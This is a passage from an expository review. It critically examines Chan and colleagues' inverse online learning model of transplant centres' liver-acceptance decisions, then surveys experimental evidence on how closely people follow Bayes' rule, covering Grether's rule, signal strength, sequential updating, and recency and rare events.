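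Mutual observability looks doubtful for transplant surgeons. For *Accept or refuse?* (2013), Loss, Drewitz and colleagues interviewed 14 surgeons, one from each of the larger German pancreas transplant centres, about how they decide on an offer. The organ's appearance was pivotal, and so was knowing and trusting the surgeon who had removed it. A registry is unlikely to record that trust. If a centre starts refusing organs because it no longer trusts the surgeon who removed them, the observer has to attribute the refusals to a changed belief about something in the record, such as the donor's age.

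Chan and colleagues defend perceived optimality by arguing that a doctor who violated it would be deliberately choosing the worse option for a patient. But a centre might violate it without malice, by refusing a risky organ to protect its success rate. Exploration also violates it. Suppose a centre accepts a few livers from an unfamiliar kind of donor to learn how well they work, gets mediocre results and stops. An observer who rules out exploration will infer that the centre expected good results and then overreacted to mediocre ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that a future version could count the information an action is expected to yield as part of its outcome.

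### From memory to decision

The agent's memory is a list of numbers. After each case, a network $F_\theta$ takes the old memory, the context, the action and the outcome, and computes the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution from which the new memory comes:

$$m_{t+1}\sim\mathcal N(g_{t+1},S_{t+1}),\qquad (g_{t+1},S_{t+1})=F_\theta(m_t,x_t,a_t,y_t)$$

The network is a multilayer perceptron, which passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The observer fits its parameters $\theta$ to the record. Another network, $D_\theta$, decodes the memory into two sets of weights, one for accepting and one for refusing. When an offer with features $x_t$ arrives, these weights give the perceived treatment effect:

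$$(w^1_t,w^0_t)=D_\theta(m_t),\qquad \tilde\tau_t=x_t^{\mathsf T}w^1_t-x_t^{\mathsf T}w^0_t$$

The agent then follows the logistic rule and accepts with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa(\tilde\tau_t-c)})$. The observer also fits the sharpness $\kappa$ and the threshold $c$.

Suppose a centre considers only how sick the patient is and how old the donor was, and its refusal weights are zero. Its memory decodes into a weight of 0.8 for sickness and −0.5 for donor age. It receives an offer for a patient 1.5 standard deviations sicker than average, from a donor one standard deviation older than average. The perceived effect is $0.8\times1.5-0.5\times1=0.7$. With $\kappa=2$ and $c=0.3$, the centre accepts with probability 0.69. Suppose it accepts, the patient dies, and the donor-age weight decoded from its new memory is −0.9, with the sickness weight unchanged. The perceived effect of an identical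 offer is now 0.3, and the centre accepts with probability 0.5.

The memory network receives nothing about the current case, not even its context. If it did, it could predict whether the centre would accept this particular liver and store that prediction in the memory, and the decoder could then choose whatever weights reproduced it. The weights would differ from case to case and wouldn't describe a general belief. Because the network computes the memory before the offer arrives, the memory must contain something that applies to any offer.

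The perceived effect is linear in the features at any one moment, although the weights can change in complicated ways over time. Chan and colleagues doubt that doctors consider higher-order terms when they assess a patient's prospects, and note that clinical guidelines often use linear cut-offs. The surgeons Loss and colleagues interviewed agreed on the main criteria, including the donor's age and laboratory results, but judged them inconsistently and had no clear cut-offs. These interviews weaken the argument from guidelines, but they are still consistent with a weighted sum, which needs no cut-off for any single feature.

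Chan and colleagues set the refusal weights $w^0_t$ to zero at every step. They have to fix these weights at some value because adding the same numbers to both sets of weights leaves the perceived effect unchanged, so no record of choices could determine the two sets separately. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a centre that has become more hopeful about transplants from one that has become more pessimistic about waiting.

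The convention also does not fix the scale of the weights. In the example, doubling both weights and the threshold while halving $\kappa$ would not change the probability of acceptance for any offer. The observer can therefore learn that a centre cares more about sickness than about donor age, but not how many extra months of life it expects from a transplant.

### Fitting a memory that nobody sees

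To find out how probable the recorded decisions are under a given $\theta$, the observer would have to average over every path the memory could have taken, and this average has no exact formula. Chan and colleagues use a standard way round the problem. A separate inference network looks at the record and proposes a distribution $q$ over the agent's memories. The observer then maximises a quantity known as the evidence lower bound, in which $h$ is the whole record and $h_{t-1:T}$ is the part from step $t-1$ to the end:

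$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal F={}&\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid x_t,m_t)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m_1\mid h)\,\|\,p(m_1)\big)\\&-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbb E_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m_t\mid m_{t-1},h_{t-1:T})\,\|\,p(m_t\mid m_{t-1},x_{t-1},a_{t-1},y_{t-1})\big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The first term is high when the proposed memories make the recorded decisions probable. (Chan and colleagues print it without the logarithm that the standard bound contains.) KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The last term uses it to compare the memory that the inference network proposes for step $t$ with the memory that the updating rule would have produced from step $t-1$. This penalizes explaining a decision by a change of memory that the updating rule would not have predicted from the agent's experience.

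The bound never exceeds the log probability of the decisions. The gap measures how far $q$ is from the correct distribution over memories, so a higher bound means a better explanation of the decisions, a more accurate $q$, or both. At each training step, the observer draws a path of memories from $q$, computes the bound along it, and adjusts the updating rule, the decoder, the choice rule and the inference network together.

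The inference network reads the record backwards, for a reason explained by Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2016) in *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models*. That paper developed this kind of model for sequences in general and applied it to music and health records. In its models, a hidden state passes from step to step and produces the data. Once the previous state is known, older data add no information about the present state, but later data do. Chan and colleagues therefore give the inference network the previous memory and a summary of everything from the latest completed case to the end of the record. A recurrent network computes this summary by working back from the end.

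*Recursive Entropic Variational Inference for Nonlinear State-Space Models* (2025) defines filtering as estimating a hidden state from the data up to the moment in question, and smoothing as estimating it from the whole record. The inference network does smoothing, so $q$ depends on decisions the agent has not yet made and cannot be the agent's own belief.

The distribution $q$ approximates the observer's posterior over the agent's memory. Suppose a centre refuses a liver, the patient dies a week later, and over the next month the centre accepts four livers of a kind it used to refuse. An observer with the whole record may become almost certain that the centre's memory changed after the death. The centre may be very unsure how well patients do without a transplant, but $q$ does not measure that uncertainty.

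The covariance $S_{t+1}$ is also easy to misread. It describes how far the agent's next memory may stray from the network's prediction, whereas $\Sigma_t$ in inverse contextual bandits described how unsure the agent was about the world. If the agent tracks its own uncertainty, that uncertainty must be part of $m_t$. A large $S_{t+1}$ also allows the memory to change for reasons unrelated to the recorded outcomes. For example, when a new surgeon with different preferences joins a centre, the observer can treat the resulting change as random drift.

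### Updating rules the network can represent

Chan and colleagues want their model to allow for people who give too much weight to recent or very bad events. They cite a review by Hertwig and Erev (2009), *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, which describes research suggesting that people are oversensitive to rare events and remember an experience by how they felt at its peak and at its end. A short family of formulas shows how one network can represent both these biases and exact Bayesian updating.

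Consider a single feature $x_t$ and the weight $w_t$ that the agent gives it when predicting the outcome of one action. The memory also contains a number $\lambda_t$ that records how much evidence the agent has accumulated, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in outcomes. After taking the action, the agent updates both numbers:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\gamma\lambda_t+\frac{x_t^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\rho\,\frac{x_t}{\sigma^2\lambda_{t+1}}\,(y_t-x_tw_t)$$

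With $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=1$, this is exact Gaussian updating for an agent that assumes the true weight is fixed. Evidence accumulates and the steps get smaller, as in the Bayesian version of inverse contextual bandits.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the agent forgets exponentially. Each outcome's influence relative to the newest is multiplied by $\gamma$ with every later case. If $x_t$ is always 1, the step size settles at $1-\gamma$ and the rule becomes the delta rule.

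If $\rho$ is 1 after outcomes at least as good as expected and larger than 1 after worse ones, the agent takes bigger steps after bad news.

The next table gives the final weight for three agents that see three outcomes of $+1$ and one of $-1$. Each starts with a weight of 0 and $\lambda=1$, and both $x_t$ and $\sigma^2$ are 1 throughout.

| Updating rule | Final weight, bad outcome last | Final weight, bad outcome first |
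|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian ($\gamma=1$, $\rho=1$) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Exponential forgetting ($\gamma=0.7$, $\rho=1$) | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Double step after bad outcomes ($\gamma=1$, $\rho=2$ after bad outcomes) | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The order of outcomes matters both to the agent that forgets and to the agent that overreacts to bad outcomes, even though the second agent forgets nothing. The three good outcomes partly correct its overreaction only if they come after the bad one. An observer who finds that a late failure does more damage than an early one therefore cannot conclude that the agent has a recency bias.

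A large enough multilayer perceptron can approximate any of these rules as closely as the observer likes, over a bounded range of inputs and with $S_{t+1}$ close to zero. It can also approximate rules that change with experience. For example, it can represent a surgeon who overreacts to the first death and reacts more calmly to the second, provided the memory records that a death has already happened. It can also represent an agent that ignores outcomes and changes its policy only as cases pass.

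But the memory has to be big enough to hold the posterior. Exact Gaussian updating with $k$ features needs $k$ means and $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances for each action. Chan and colleagues list 34 variables for their liver data, which would make 629 numbers per action. In their notation, the memory has as many dimensions as the context. If they built it that way, it had room for the means but not also the covariances, and the fitted model could at best approximate a full Bayesian learner.

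A network's ability to represent a rule is also no evidence that an agent follows it. The observer cannot tell from the fitted parameters whether the network has learned to forget or to overreact, and so has to probe it. For example, the observer can give the network the same memory and context twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, and compare the results.

### A test on simulated agents

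In an appendix, Chan and colleagues test the method on simulated agents whose beliefs they know. Each context has five features, and the true outcome of each action is a weighted sum of them. The agent starts with weights drawn at random, chooses by the logistic rule with $\kappa=1$ and $c=0$, and then corrects the weights for the action it took:

$$w_a\leftarrow w_a-\eta\,(\tilde y-y)\,x$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the outcome the agent predicted, $y$ is the outcome it got, and $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate. This is the delta rule applied to several features, and the features most prominent in the case receive the largest correction.

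Chan and colleagues simulated 10,000 records of 50 decisions each. Inverse online learning correctly identified which action the agent expected to turn out better 99% of the time. An observer who estimated the true treatment effect and assumed that the agent acted on it was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The test scores beliefs, not just choices, which no test on real doctors can do, and 99% is a very good result. But that figure shows only that the observer knew which option the agent preferred. Chan and colleagues do not report how well the method recovered the strength of that preference or the rule behind it. They also describe the comparison as an extreme example, designed to make existing approaches fail. A harder comparison would have been with an observer who assumed Bayesian updating, or one who knew that the agent used gradient descent and only had to estimate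 $\eta$.

The simulated agent has a recency bias because its learning rate stays constant even though the true weights never change. Chan and colleagues could have checked whether the fitted memory showed the same bias, but they don't report doing so. None of their simulated agents overreacts to bad outcomes.

The simulation also let the observer see the same rule in 10,000 separate records, each with a fresh start. A transplant centre provides one long record, in which learning coincides with everything else that changes over the years. Chan and colleagues say that the method works best with abundant data and can otherwise overfit.

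### Liver offers at one centre

The real data cover livers from deceased donors and come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages the American waiting list. Chan and colleagues dropped records with missing donor or recipient information, which left about 500,000 records from 31 centres. They treat a transplant centre as the agent because the available data do not allow them to follow individual doctors.

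Chan and colleagues trained the model on a centre with 114,314 records, tuned it on one with 21,067 and tested its predictions on one with 14,295. They used only the training centre to analyse what the agent believed and how it reacted, so their findings about the severity score and bad outcomes describe one centre. They do not report whether these findings hold at the other 30 centres.

The 34 variables fit mutual observability poorly. They include the time between the organ's removal from the donor and its transplantation, which a centre can only estimate when it receives an offer. If the centre refuses, there is no such time for that patient. Chan and colleagues also describe earlier refusals of the organ as part of what a clinician considers, but their list of variables does not include them. A surgeon may well take five previous refusals as a sign that something is wrong with a liver.

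Chan and colleagues decoded the memory at two-year intervals to see which features mattered. When the MELD score came into use in 2002, it was the main consideration in accepting an offer. Its weight then fell and the policy stabilised. They attribute this to clinicians' growing reluctance to rely on a single score, with some even declining livers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match.

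As support, they cite a finding that 84% of patients who died waiting had a MELD score of at least 15 and had previously declined at least one offer. The figure comes from *An Examination of Liver Offers to Candidates on the Liver Transplant Wait-List*, which excluded candidates whose final score was below 15. Every patient in the analysis therefore had a final score of at least 15, so the figure provides no evidence about whether centres were giving the score less weight.

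The fall in the weight may also have another explanation. The variables include creatinine, INR and bilirubin, the three blood measurements used to calculate the score. When a model contains both the score and its components, weight can shift from the score to the components with little effect on the predictions. If the centre went on favouring patients with high creatinine and INR, the score's own weight could fall while sickness mattered as much as before. The combined effect of the score and its components would distinguish these possibilities, but Chan and colleagues do not report it.

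A centre's policy can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one surgeon always gives the MELD score a lot of weight, another always gives it little, and the second gradually takes over more of the decisions. The centre's average weight falls although neither surgeon has learned anything. *It's not necessarily science based* reports interviews with 9 surgeons and 10 transplant coordinators from British heart and lung centres about how they decide on offers. The themes included learning from experience and "microculture", meaning the working relationships within a team, a department and the wider community. A memory fitted to a whole centre mixes the effects of individual learning, microculture and changes in who makes the decisions.

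### The reaction to bad outcomes

The evidence for a strong reaction to bad outcomes is a single plot. Chan and colleagues took cases in which the centre had refused a liver and measured how far its decision boundary moved by the next step. The boundary separates the offers the model predicts the centre will accept from the rest. A bad outcome for the patient moved the boundary further than a good one, in the direction that made another refusal less likely.

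The direction makes sense for an agent that learns from its mistakes. The difference in size might suggest a negativity bias, but Chan and colleagues did not compute how strongly a Bayesian would have reacted. A Bayesian who expected four in five refused patients to do well would also move four times as far after a bad outcome as after a good one, because the bad outcome was more surprising.

Timing could produce the same asymmetry. The model treats the outcome of each case as known before the next decision, but centres learn outcomes late, and good ones later than bad ones. A centre may hear within days that a patient it refused a liver for has died, but it can confirm long-term survival only after years. Even a centre that gave good and bad outcomes equal weight would therefore react sooner to deaths, and the model would show bad outcomes having more effect on the next decision.

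Chan and colleagues acknowledge the delay and reply that the most powerful signal is usually a death very soon after the decision. *Declined Organs for Liver Transplantation*, a study of 600 patients on a waiting list, gives some support for this. Among the 111 patients without liver cancer who died or left the list because of their disease, the median time from the last offer to that event was 9 days, but the range was 1 to 437 days. Even 9 days is a long time at a busy centre. If the training centre's 114,314 records cover about twenty years, it faced about 16 decisions a day, or about 140 in nine days. In the model, the centre would then know about the typical death roughly 140 decisions too early.

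The plot covers only refused offers. Chan and colleagues do not report how centres respond when they accept a doubtful liver and the patient dies, although becoming more cautious after such a death would be a more natural example of overreaction. If bad outcomes after acceptance also moved the boundary further than good ones, it would be more likely that centres are sensitive to bad news in general. If this happened only after refusals, an explanation specific to waiting patients, such as the timing of their deaths, would be more plausible.

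The plot also shows the fitted network's behaviour. The plot's spread reflects differences between cases, not how much the result would change if Chan and colleagues retrained the model or used another centre. They could have checked the finding without a model by counting how often the centre accepted similar livers in the weeks after it learned of such a death, compared with other times.

They did not measure recency, because the plot shows only the step immediately after an outcome and not how long the effect lasts. To measure a recency bias, they would have had to change an outcome one, ten or a hundred cases back, run the fitted memory forward each time, and see how the effect on the current decision declined with distance. They could then have compared that decline with the one Bayes' rule implies for a world that changes as fast as liver medicine does. Researchers have since studied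 how past rewards shape choice in laboratory tasks. For example, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* combines neural networks with psychological models.

### Predicting the next decision

Nobody knows what the centres believed, so Chan and colleagues compared their method with others by how well each predicted decisions at the test centre. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing scores 0.5. Average precision is high if the offers a method ranks as most likely to be accepted were accepted.

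| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imitator | 0.798 | 0.647 |
| Deep imitator | 0.803 | 0.655 |
| Imitator with a constraint on the rewards it implies | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Agent assumed to know the true effects | 0.553 | 0.510 |
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 | 0.677 |

The imitators learn to predict the decision from the context, without modelling why the agent made it. The method in the fourth row first estimates from the data how much transplants help, then assumes that the centre always picks the better option. Its poor score suggests that the centre was not acting on those estimates. The centre may have misjudged the true effects, but the estimates may also be wrong, because they come from patients whom doctors selected for transplant for reasons only partly recorded. Chan and colleagues attribute the result to unrealistic causal assumptions.

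The lead over the deep imitator is 0.021, several times the reported margins of error of 0.006 and 0.002. Chan and colleagues attribute it to their policy's ability to change over time. But their method uses the centre's past decisions, while the imitators use only the current case. A memory that only tracked how often the centre had recently accepted livers might predict better than an imitator without containing any belief about survival. An imitator with a recurrent memory and no treatment effects would have been a fairer comparison. Retraining the model with the outcomes shuffled would also have been informative, because if the score had stayed at 0.824, the outcomes could not have been contributing to it.

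Acceptance rates also differ greatly between centres. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites an American study in which centres accepted 37.4% of 23,740 livers for the first patient they were offered to, and another in which the adjusted acceptance rate for hearts ranged from 12.3% at one centre to 61.5% at another. The AUC measures only how well a method ranks offers, so a model trained at a strict centre could rank a lenient centre's offers well and still badly misestimate how likely that centre was to accept them.

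It is also unclear how Chan and colleagues calculated the score. The inference network reads the whole record, including the decision the model must predict. A fair test has to run only the updating rule, forward from the past, and they do not state that they did this. If they drew the test centre's memories from the inference network, some of the lead could come from information about the decisions being predicted.

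Chan and colleagues also predicted decisions in three hospital datasets: antibiotics for 23,106 intensive-care patients, corticosteroids for about 5,800 people with cystic fibrosis, and oxygen for 6,321 patients on general wards. The AUC was 0.942 for cystic fibrosis and 0.965 on the wards. In intensive care it was 0.686, with a margin of error of 0.092, too wide to distinguish it from the deep imitator's 0.668. None of the datasets includes outcomes, so they used the patient's next state instead. Each record also follows one patient through a series of decisions, and a patient on oxygen now will often still be on it four hours later. A memory can therefore predict the next decision from the last one alone, whatever the doctor believes about oxygen.

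## How closely people follow Bayes' rule

Chan and colleagues doubted that people update as Bayesians, but records of liver offers cannot show whether people do, because nobody knows what the transplant centres believed or everything their surgeons noticed. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems. In the standard design, the experimenter fills two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls and picks one urn at random, with probabilities the participant knows. The experimenter then draws a few balls from that urn and asks the participant how likely it is that the balls came from each urn. Because the experimenter sets the prior and controls the evidence, anyone can calculate the posterior and compare it with the participant's answer.

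### Reasons to expect Bayesian updating, and reasons not to

An agent that has a correct model and updates by Bayes' rule holds beliefs as accurate as its evidence allows. *Belief Updating* (Barron, 2019) mentions the argument that evolution should therefore have favoured people who process information this way. Bayesian models have also done well at describing how people perceive objects, control their movements and infer causes. In urn experiments, the average answer is often close to the posterior, but this can happen even when individuals' answers are not, because overreactions and underreactions cancel out. In Barron's experiment, average updating was nearly Bayesian, yet the estimated weight that individuals gave to new evidence ranged from almost nothing to about three and a half times the correct amount.

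The main theoretical objection is that exact updating takes too much computation. To get the denominator of Bayes' rule, an agent has to add up the probability of the evidence under every possibility it still considers. This is easy with two urns, but thirty unknown yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a billion combinations. With continuous quantities the sum becomes an integral, which is often hard to compute, as Strzalecki (2024) notes in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*. The objection explains why a surgeon might not be an exact Bayesian, but it doesn't directly explain why people also make mistakes with two urns, unless they bring habits formed on harder problems into the laboratory.

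The resource-rational view falls between these positions. It holds that people have limited time, attention and memory and use them about as well as they can. On this view, their updating approximates Bayes' rule, and their errors should follow from these limits. For example, someone who finds it hard to judge how informative a clue is might treat all clues as moderately informative. That would be a sensible guess, but it would make them overreact to weak clues and underreact to strong ones.

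### Grether's rule

To measure departures from Bayes' rule, economists usually use a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980. It raises the prior and the likelihood to powers:

$$P(h\mid e)\;\propto\;P(h)^{a}\,P(e\mid h)^{b}$$

For two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$, taking logarithms of the odds gives a straight-line relationship:

$$\ln\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=a\,\ln\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+b\,\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

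An experimenter who knows the prior and the evidence can therefore estimate both exponents by regression. Bayes' rule is the case $a=b=1$. The exponent $a$ measures how much weight the agent gives to its prior. If $a$ is below 1, the agent acts as if its prior had been closer to even odds, an error known as base-rate neglect. The exponent $b$ measures how much weight the agent gives to the new evidence. It underreacts if $b$ is below 1 and overreacts if $b$ is above 1.

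Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. After a positive test, the posterior probability of disease is 7.5%. An agent with $a=0.5$ and $b=1$ would put it at 45%, and one with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$ would put it at 2.8%.

When evidence arrives piece by piece, an $a$ below 1 also produces a recency bias, because each update multiplies the influence of all earlier evidence on the log odds by $a$. Changing $b$ alone does not, because the order of the evidence makes no difference when $a=1$.

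Strzalecki shows that an agent following Grether's rule can be doing its best by a standard slightly different from the Bayesian one. Let $p$ be the prior, $f(x\mid s)$ the probability of the evidence $x$ in state $s$, and $q$ the new belief. The agent chooses $q$ to minimise

$$\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\;-\;\lambda\sum_s q(s)\ln f(x\mid s)\;+\;\mu H(q)$$

The first term grows as the belief moves away from the prior. The second falls as the belief fits the evidence better. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the belief, which is high when the belief spreads over many states. With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0$, the best choice is exactly the Bayesian posterior. For other values, as long as $\mu$ is below 1, collecting the terms in $\ln q$ gives Grether's rule with

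$$a=\frac{1}{1-\mu},\qquad b=\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}$$

An agent that does not fully trust its model of the evidence has $\lambda$ below 1. Some statisticians recommend a $\lambda$ below 1 as protection against a misspecified model. An agent that dislikes being nearly certain has a negative $\mu$. Exponents of $a=b=0.7$ correspond to $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=-0.43$, so this agent fully trusts its evidence, and its avoidance of extreme beliefs explains both exponents.

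This derivation may explain the exponents, but other mechanisms can produce the same values. Aydogan (2017), in *Decisions from Experience and from Description*, models underreaction as inattention, with an agent that misses some signals and applies Bayes' rule to those it perceives. If it misses 30% of them at random, its log odds will on average move 70% as far as they should, and an experimenter will estimate $b$ at about 0.7. Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agent is similar, except that it loses the evidence after seeing it.

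### Weak and strong evidence

In a 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, Daniel Benjamin uses Grether's exponents to classify the findings. He concludes that people usually give too little weight to both new evidence and their priors, and that underreaction to evidence is far more common than overreaction.

Both conclusions depend on which problems the experimenters chose. According to *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022), almost all the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from problems like the disease test, in which the condition is very rare and the test is accurate. The correct answer to such problems is often close to zero, so a tendency to avoid extreme answers would look like base-rate neglect.

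The experiments on new evidence also covered a narrow range of signal strengths. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that none of the more than 500 standard two-urn conditions listed in Benjamin's appendix used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. They therefore showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths. Each person started from even odds, so after a signal that was right with probability $p$, the Bayesian posterior was $p$.

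Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreacted to signals that were right at least two thirds of the time and overreacted to those that were right less than 60% of the time. In between, people showed no clear error. The study measured the strength $S$ of a signal that is right with probability $p$ by its log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and found that people on average treat it as having strength $0.88\,S^{0.76}$. The table shows what this curve implies.

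| Posterior | Average answer on the fitted curve | Implied exponent $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.519 | 1.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.609 | 1.09 |
| 0.64 | 0.641 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.832 | 0.73 |

No single value of $b$ describes these people. An observer who estimated $b$ from strong signals would wrongly predict underreaction to weak ones, which make up most of what people learn from day to day. For example, a single transplant is weak evidence about how well a class of livers performs. If surgeons resemble the participants, they probably overreact to individual cases. They may underreact to a long run of cases, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people respond too little to the number of signals they have seen.

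Augenblick and colleagues favour an explanation close to the resource-rational view, in which people perceive the strength of a signal imprecisely and their perceptions shift towards intermediate strengths. Supporting this, participants made larger errors in both directions if they scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection or if their perceptions of signal strength varied more. Participants with more practice in the task made smaller errors. A general tendency to underreact would not produce this pattern.

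Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same errors in markets, where nobody knows the correct posterior. Their test uses the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, only as much as the uncertainty of those beliefs falls. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief $p$ as $p(1-p)$. Suppose a person starts at 0.5, gets a clue that is right 60% of the time, and then learns the truth. A Bayesian goes to 0.6 or 0.4 after the clue, and total movement averages 0.25, the same as the initial uncertainty. Someone who overreacts by going to 0.7 or 0.3 moves by 0.29 on average.

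The data came from more than 20,000 sporting events and about 5,500 days of trading in options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The beliefs implied by prices moved too much long before the outcome, when each day's news revealed little about it. They tended to move too little near the end, when news was more informative. Laboratory experiments show the same pattern with less money at stake. However, prices reflect many traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. The test also assumes that initial beliefs are right on average, so Bayesian traders with a misspecified model could fail it.

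### Evidence that arrives in sequence

In most of these experiments, people update once, but an agent that learns over time has to update its own earlier beliefs. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested whether people's latest beliefs are sufficient statistics for their next update, as a Bayesian's would be. Participants watched four cards being drawn, with replacement, from one of two decks that contained blue and orange cards in opposite proportions. After each card, they stated the probability that it came from the mostly blue deck. The majority color made up 60% of each deck for some participants and 80% for others.

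Sarnoff first varied the order of the cards. In the 60% version, two blue cards and one orange card give a posterior of 0.60 in any order. Participants' answers were about 9 percentage points lower when the orange card came last than when it came first or second. This difference came from between a quarter and a third of participants, who often switched to favouring the orange deck although most of the cards were blue. Order had almost no effect on the rest. Averaged over the different orders, the answers were 0.58 after these three cards, compared with the posterior of 0.60, and 0.687 after three blue cards and one orange, compared with a posterior of 0.69.

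The minority's overreaction did not last. If the next card was blue, the gap between answers when the orange card had come second and when it had come third fell from 9 points to 1. Kieren and colleagues found the same overreaction and correction in a separate experiment. Exponential forgetting does not easily produce this pattern. Under Grether's rule with $a=0.7$, seven tenths of the gap in log odds would remain after the next card. A much smaller $a$ would close the gap faster, but the agent would then forget the earlier blue cards too, and its answers would end too low unless it also exaggerated each new card.

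Sarnoff's second test concerns what the participants carried in memory. After the sequences, the same people got one-card problems that began from a stated prior. Sarnoff matched each step of a sequence to a problem with the same starting belief and the same card. If people update using only their current belief and the new card, someone who reached 65% during a sequence and then saw a blue card should give the same answer as if they had been told to start from 65%. This holds even if their updating rule is biased.

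It failed for most of the population. In the 60% version, when the last card was blue, answers in the sequence were 3.8 points higher than in the matched problem after three cards and 6.9 points higher after four. In the 80% version, the differences were 4.1 and 13.6 points. People might trust a belief they have formed themselves more than a number the experimenter supplies, but the total number of cards also mattered after Sarnoff had allowed for the matched answers. For example, one blue card supports the blue deck exactly as strongly as two blue cards and one orange, but people were 4 to 10 points more confident when the same net evidence came after more cards. Sarnoff suggests that they were judging the whole set of cards afresh, perhaps by the frequency of each colour.

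These people's answers therefore depended on information that was not in their last stated belief. For the same reason, Grether's rule fitted the sequences poorly after the first card, whatever exponents Sarnoff used. An observer modelling such people would need a memory state that holds something like a count as well as a belief.

The screen kept showing all the cards so far, so participants could reconsider the whole history without remembering any of it. This limits how far the result applies to memory outside the laboratory. A surgeon who only vaguely remembers last year's cases may have to rely much more on a current belief. Sarnoff also excluded people who made mistakes in half or more of their decisions. Ignoring the prior completely counted as a mistake, so the remaining sample probably understates base-rate neglect.

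### A Bayesian majority with unusual priors

Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Their 84 students chose between sure amounts of money and a bet that paid \$33 if the next marble from an urn was a given colour and \$5 if it wasn't. They made these choices at the start, after three draws and again after six. The students did not state their beliefs, so the researchers had to infer them from these choices, although they knew all the evidence the students had seen.

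Each urn held four marbles, including at least one black and one white. The students saw how the experimenter selected the contents of one kind of urn, but had no information about the selection for the other kind. Bland and Rosokha compared a Bayesian with an agent who starts with a set of priors, discards those that fit the draws badly, updates the rest by Bayes' rule and acts on the least favourable posterior. They estimated that 60% of the students were Bayesian with both kinds of urn, and another 25% only when they knew how the contents had been selected.

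The 60% estimate depends on letting the students have priors that contradict what they had been shown. When Bland and Rosokha required the priors to cover only the three possible mixtures of marbles, the estimated share who were Bayesian with both urns fell to 22%. The data overwhelmingly favoured the freer priors. These typically carried only as much weight as about three draws, so a student with such a prior who saw six black marbles in a row would give the next one an 83% chance of being black, even though the chance was at most 75% for any urn in the experiment. A second version of the model, which ruled out such impossible chances but still let the strength of the prior vary, also classed about 60% as Bayesian.

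So most of these students updated like Bayesians with the wrong prior. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still have looked Bayesian if compared with an agent with Grether's exponents, because Bland and Rosokha did not include one. A weak prior and a small $a$ both make people respond strongly to the first few draws. The more freedom an observer allows in the prior, the more kinds of behaviour will look Bayesian.

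### Recency and rare events in decisions from experience

Hertwig and Erev's 2009 review, which Chan and colleagues cite for both recency and negativity, is mainly about rare events. It compares people who read the possible outcomes and their probabilities with people who learn them by trying the options. Some learners see only what their chosen option pays, some also see what the other option would have paid, and some sample both freely before making one choice that determines their payoff.

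As Aydogan summarises this literature, people who read descriptions tend to give rare, extreme outcomes too much weight, but people who learn from experience choose as if they gave them too little. Transplant centres learn largely from experience, so if they behaved like the second group, they would give too little weight to a rare disaster, which is the opposite of what Chan and colleagues want the review to support. The finding also covers rare good outcomes, so it concerns how often outcomes happen and is poor evidence for a bias towards bad ones in particular.

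The evidence for a recency bias is also indirect. It comes from the finding that people remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end. Giving extra weight to the end resembles a recency bias, but the finding is about how people remember feeling during an episode, not what they expect to happen next time.

A recency bias could, however, make people neglect rare events. Suppose an event happens on 10% of trials and a person tracks its probability using a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The person's estimate will be below 10% about 64% of the time, because the effect of the last occurrence has faded. Each new occurrence raises the estimate to at least 30%, so the person will then briefly overestimate the risk.

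Other explanations fit the same choices. Someone who tries an option only ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing a 10% event, and in that case will underestimate its probability even if they update without bias. Aydogan reports that such sampling error explains only part of the difference between description and experience. A person who prefers a certain \$1 to a 10% chance of \$10 may also believe the stated probability but dislike the gamble. Aydogan could account for the results of two earlier studies by assuming that people estimate probabilities as Bayesians and then distort them when they choose. On that account, an observer can learn little about how people update from their neglect of rare events.

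To isolate the effect of recency, an experimenter has to move the same outcome earlier or later and change nothing else, as Sarnoff did with the orange card. Sarnoff notes that some earlier experiments of this kind found a recency bias, while others found that people favoured evidence that agreed with their existing beliefs. Researchers can also measure recency from long records of repeated choices, which they have begun to analyse with neural networks.

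### Good news and bad news

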